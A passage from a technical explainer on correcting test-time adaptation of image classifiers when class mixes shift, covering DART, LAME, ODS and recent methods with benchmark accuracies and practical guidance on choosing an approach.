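Jang and Chung's correction module, DART, targets the normalization error itself. They train it before deployment, in these steps:

1. Draw batches of labelled training images with widely varying class mixes, using a Dirichlet distribution.
2. Run the classifier on each batch with that batch's own normalization statistics, so that it makes the errors an imbalanced test batch would cause.
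3. Feed the batch's average prediction and its prediction deviation (the confidence measure from the previous section) into a small two-layer network.
4. Use the network's outputs, a $K\times K$ matrix $W_B$ and a vector $b_B$, to change the logits $z$ of every image in the batch to $zW_B+b_B$.
5. Adjust the small network to lower the cross-entropy between the new predictions and the true labels.

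The vector adds the same amounts to the scores of every image in a batch, whereas the effect of the matrix depends on the image's other scores. Suppose an image of an airplane gets scores of 3.0 for airplane, 3.5 for ship and 0 for frog. Adding half of the ship score to the airplane score gives 4.75 and corrects the label. An image of a frog with scores of 3.0, 0 and 4.0 keeps its label because its ship score is 0. Adding a flat 1.75 to every airplane score would also correct the first image, but it would misclassify the frog as an airplane.

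A balanced batch needs no correction, so training includes a second loss on balanced batches:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{bal}}=\mathrm{MSE}(W_B,I)+\mathrm{MSE}(b_B,0)$$

This term pulls the matrix towards the identity and the vector towards zero, values that together leave the logits unchanged. On balanced CIFAR-10-C, DART with TENT scored 84.4% without the term and 86.4% with it. With batch-norm adaptation alone, the term made no real difference on balanced data, so its main use is to protect later parameter updates.

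At test time the module needs no labels and computes a new matrix and vector for each batch. Its training images are all clean, but it also works on corrupted ones because the confusions are much the same. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Test images | Frozen | Batch-norm adaptation | With DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, balanced | 71.7 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C, ρ = 10 | 71.3 | 79.0 | 84.7 |
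| CIFAR-10-C, ρ = 100 | 71.4 | 67.0 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C, one class with 69% | 71.7 | 50.0 | 76.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C, one class with 99.8% | 71.7 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (no added corruption), ρ = 100 | 88.3 | 64.6 | 85.6 |

At $\rho=100$, DART brings accuracy back to the level of balanced data, but it doesn't use all the information in the class proportions. When one class makes up 99.8% of the images, a method that identified this class in each batch and always predicted it would score 99.8%, compared with 82.4% for DART.

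In the ablation at $\rho=100$, a module that outputs only the vector scores 80.7%, one that outputs only the matrix scores 83.0%, and the full module scores 85.1%. The vector alone thus provides 13.7 points of the full module's 18.1-point gain. At $\rho=10$ the matrix is only 0.4 points better than the vector. This fits the four-class model, where a vector is enough as long as its entries reflect the similarities between classes.

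Jang and Chung ran two more tests related to the design of the label shift adapter. When they made their module output changes to the features and classifier weights, as the adapter does, accuracy at $\rho=100$ was 82.3% and varied more between runs. When they trained DART on only three class mixes (uniform, long-tailed and reversed), it did better than with Dirichlet sampling on the long-tailed set, scoring 87.3%, but much worse on streams dominated by one class. A narrow range of training mixes is fine if the engineer can predict the class mix in deployment.

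Both methods need labelled training data before deployment, so someone who has only downloaded a finished model can't use them. Training DART for CIFAR-10 took only about seven minutes on one graphics processor. Jang and Chung also trained it on 50 synthetic images per class, condensed from the original data, and kept 14.4 of the 18.1 points at $\rho=100$, but someone with the original data still has to produce those images.

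### Corrections for a thousand classes

For 1,000 classes, the matrix has a million entries, and a hidden layer of 1,000 units would need about a billion weights to produce them. The number of possible class mixes also grows with the number of classes, so the module's training can cover only a small fraction of them.

Jang and Chung's variant for many classes, DART-split, divides the work. One part uses the prediction deviation to decide whether a batch is severely imbalanced, and only then does the other part correct the logits. On ImageNet-C they also set the vector and all off-diagonal entries of the matrix to zero. That leaves one multiplier per class, so the correction can no longer move score from "ship" to "airplane". Accuracies are again in per cent:

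| Benchmark and share of the dominant class | Frozen | Batch-norm adaptation | With DART-split |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-C, 67% | 41.5 | 29.1 | 45.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C, 83% | 41.4 | 18.8 | 50.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C, 99.8% | 41.5 | 9.3 | 49.1 |
| ImageNet-C, 50% | 18.0 | 19.8 | 20.0 |
| ImageNet-C, 83% | 18.0 | 8.4 | 11.5 |
| ImageNet-C, 99.8% | 18.1 | 3.4 | 8.2 |

On CIFAR-100-C, the corrected model outperforms the frozen one in every case. On ImageNet-C with a dominant share of 83% (an imbalance ratio of 5,000), the correction improves batch-norm adaptation by 3.1 points but leaves it 6.5 points below the frozen model.

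The split version is also too insensitive to milder shifts. On long-tailed CIFAR-10-C, it scored 78.4% at $\rho=10$, slightly below uncorrected adaptation, and 76.1% at $\rho=100$, nine points below the original DART.

### Using neighbouring test images

Another group of methods needs no training data and compares the test images with each other. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, leave the network frozen and change only its output probabilities. Their method, LAME, looks for new probabilities $\tilde p_i$ that stay close to the network's own, $q_i$, but agree between images with similar features:

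$$\min_{\tilde p}\ \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(\tilde p_i\,\|\,q_i)-\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,\tilde p_i^{\top}\tilde p_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the similarity between images $i$ and $j$. LAME solves this by repeating one update until the probabilities settle:

$$\tilde p_{ik}\propto q_{ik}\exp\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,\tilde p_{jk}\Big)$$

Suppose the network gives a blurred picture probabilities of 0.45 for deer and 0.55 for fox. The picture has two neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.5 and a deer probability of 0.9. LAME's update multiplies the deer probability by $e^{0.9}$ and the fox probability by $e^{0.1}$, then normalises, which gives about 0.65 for deer. In a run of deer pictures most neighbours are deer, so LAME shifts predictions towards deer without estimating the class mix.

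Boudiaf and colleagues tested each method with a single set of settings across seven scenarios, including random and class-ordered streams, uneven class shares and video. With a ResNet-50, LAME's accuracy averaged 55.7%, compared with 52.1% for the frozen model, 49.7% for TENT and 49.3% for batch-norm adaptation. On streams that weren't in random order, LAME beat the frozen model by 6.7 points on average. On balanced corrupted images in random order, it gained nothing and at worst lost about half a point.

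Neighbouring images' predictions can't be used to correct an error they all share. Jang and Chung tried a noisy-label technique that assumes neighbouring images have the same true class and looks for disagreements among their predicted labels. They found almost none, because batch-norm adaptation had given whole groups of neighbours the same wrong label. This probably explains why LAME reached only 70.6% at $\rho=100$ in their tests, where it seems to have been applied to the batch-norm-adapted model, which scored 67.0% without it. In Park and colleagues' tests with long-tailed training, LAME averaged 43.7% on CIFAR-10-C, slightly below the frozen model's 45.1%.

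ODS, the method of Zhou and colleagues, combines neighbour information with adaptation. It applies LAME's update to the original model's probabilities but measures similarity with the adapted model's features, which should be less affected by corruption. A queue of recent labels gives the estimated class shares, and ODS uses them to reduce the weight of common classes in the entropy loss. The final prediction is a geometric mean of the neighbour-based probabilities $\tilde p$ and the adapted model's probabilities $f$:

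$$\hat p_{ik}\propto\sqrt{\tilde p_{ik}\,f_{ik}}$$

Zhou and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10-C with selected classes 2, 5 or 10 times as common as the rest. Accuracies are in per cent, and ODS here runs on top of NOTE:

| Method | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 56.4 | 56.1 | 55.8 |
| Batch-norm adaptation | 78.3 | 71.8 | 60.7 |
| LAME | 79.0 | 75.2 | 68.2 |
| NOTE | 78.8 | 78.0 | 77.2 |
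| NOTE with LAME | 77.3 | 76.8 | 78.4 |
| ODS | 81.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |

Almost all of the gain comes from changing the predictions. At a ratio of 10, reweighting the loss alone left NOTE at 77.2%, and the geometric mean raised it to 80.7%. Ordinary prior correction, which adds the log of the estimated shares to the scores, gave 79.5%.

Prior correction helped here, although it hurt in Park and colleagues' comparison. The likely reasons are that this network was trained on balanced data and that ODS estimated the class shares about twice as accurately, by KL divergence, as NOTE or LAME did. Normalization probably doesn't explain the difference, because the normalization layers limited the effect of the batch's class mix in both experiments.

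### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods often return to a simple prior correction, but they differ in the direction they apply it. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) treats the running average of a model's predictions as an estimate of the class shares in the test data, and favours the classes the model predicts often. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) treats the same kind of average as a bias that has built up in the model, and shifts the predictions towards equal class shares.

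When a classifier predicts one class more often than others, it can be right either to use the predicted shares as the test shares or to treat them as bias and correct towards equal shares. In the one-dimensional example with a 90/10 mix, a frozen classifier trained on equal shares predicts the common class for 77% of the data and is 84% accurate. Using the 77% as the test share raises accuracy to about 92%, while correcting towards equal shares lowers it to about 68%. But correcting towards equal shares is the sensible choice for the foggy images, a quarter of which a network labelled as geysers. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* states that its correction presumes nearly equal class shares, so it isn't meant for a camera that photographs mostly deer.

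*Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* reports a similar trade-off in correcting for the training prior. Dividing predictions by the training class shares helped when the test stream was nearly uniform across classes, but hurt when the stream kept the training imbalance. Dividing by equal shares was safer because it still beat the unadapted model under label shift.

Other methods improve the adaptation without adjusting the class prior. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) normalizes using neighbouring images. Its average accuracy on Dirichlet-ordered corrupted streams was about 5 points higher than that of the best competing method. DeYO's accuracy fell below 20% on CIFAR-100-C under strong ordering. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports a 3.9% improvement over DeYO on streams with imbalanced classes.

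The clearest recent comparison with a frozen model is in *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*, which tests vision transformers with weights and activations stored at six-bit precision on ImageNet-C. The frozen model scores 47.6%. The paper's method, QuAR, scores 54.6% on balanced streams and 54.7% when one class makes up 99.8% of each stretch of the stream. Four of the five other methods also stay above the frozen model at every imbalance ratio, and the fifth, T3A, drops just below it at the highest. None of these methods needs a class correction to avoid collapse, but none benefits from the class order either, even when nearly every image in a stretch has the same label.

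### Choosing between a frozen, an adapted and a corrected model

For clean or mildly corrupted images, the frozen model is usually the best choice, because batch-norm adaptation does damage that a correction only reduces. On CIFAR-10.1 at $\rho=100$, DART improved the adapted model by 21 points, but it remained 2.7 points below the frozen one. If the class mix is known or easy to estimate, prior correction can be applied directly to the frozen model. LAME is an option when similar images arrive together.

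Adaptation is the better choice when corruption is severe, provided that the batches have roughly the same class mix as the training data. With about ten classes and access to the training data, adding DART is a sensible precaution, since it does not measurably reduce accuracy on balanced batches. Whether the model should also update its parameters is less clear. On CIFAR-10-C streams with 99.8% of one class, DART scored 82.4% with batch-norm adaptation alone. With TENT, which also updates parameters, it scored 71.5%, about the same as the frozen model.

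With many classes, whether to adapt the model depends on how much one class dominates. In Jang and Chung's ImageNet-C tests, ODS combined with TENT reached 30.3% accuracy when one class made up half the images, compared with 18.0% for the frozen model. When one class made up 83% of the images, accuracy was 14.6%, or 17.1% with DART-split added, both below the frozen model's. If replacing the model is an option, a transformer without batch normalization would avoid much of this problem.

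A camera trap with fifty species falls between these benchmarks, and published results can't show which option is best for it. An engineer with labelled images could blur them to match the dirty lens, arrange them into streams with plausible mixes of animals, and compare all the options. The streams should include the most lopsided mix she expects. Boudiaf and colleagues found that TENT settings chosen for one scenario could reduce accuracy in another to as much as 66 points below the frozen model's, and that the entropy of the predictions didn't clearly reveal the failure.
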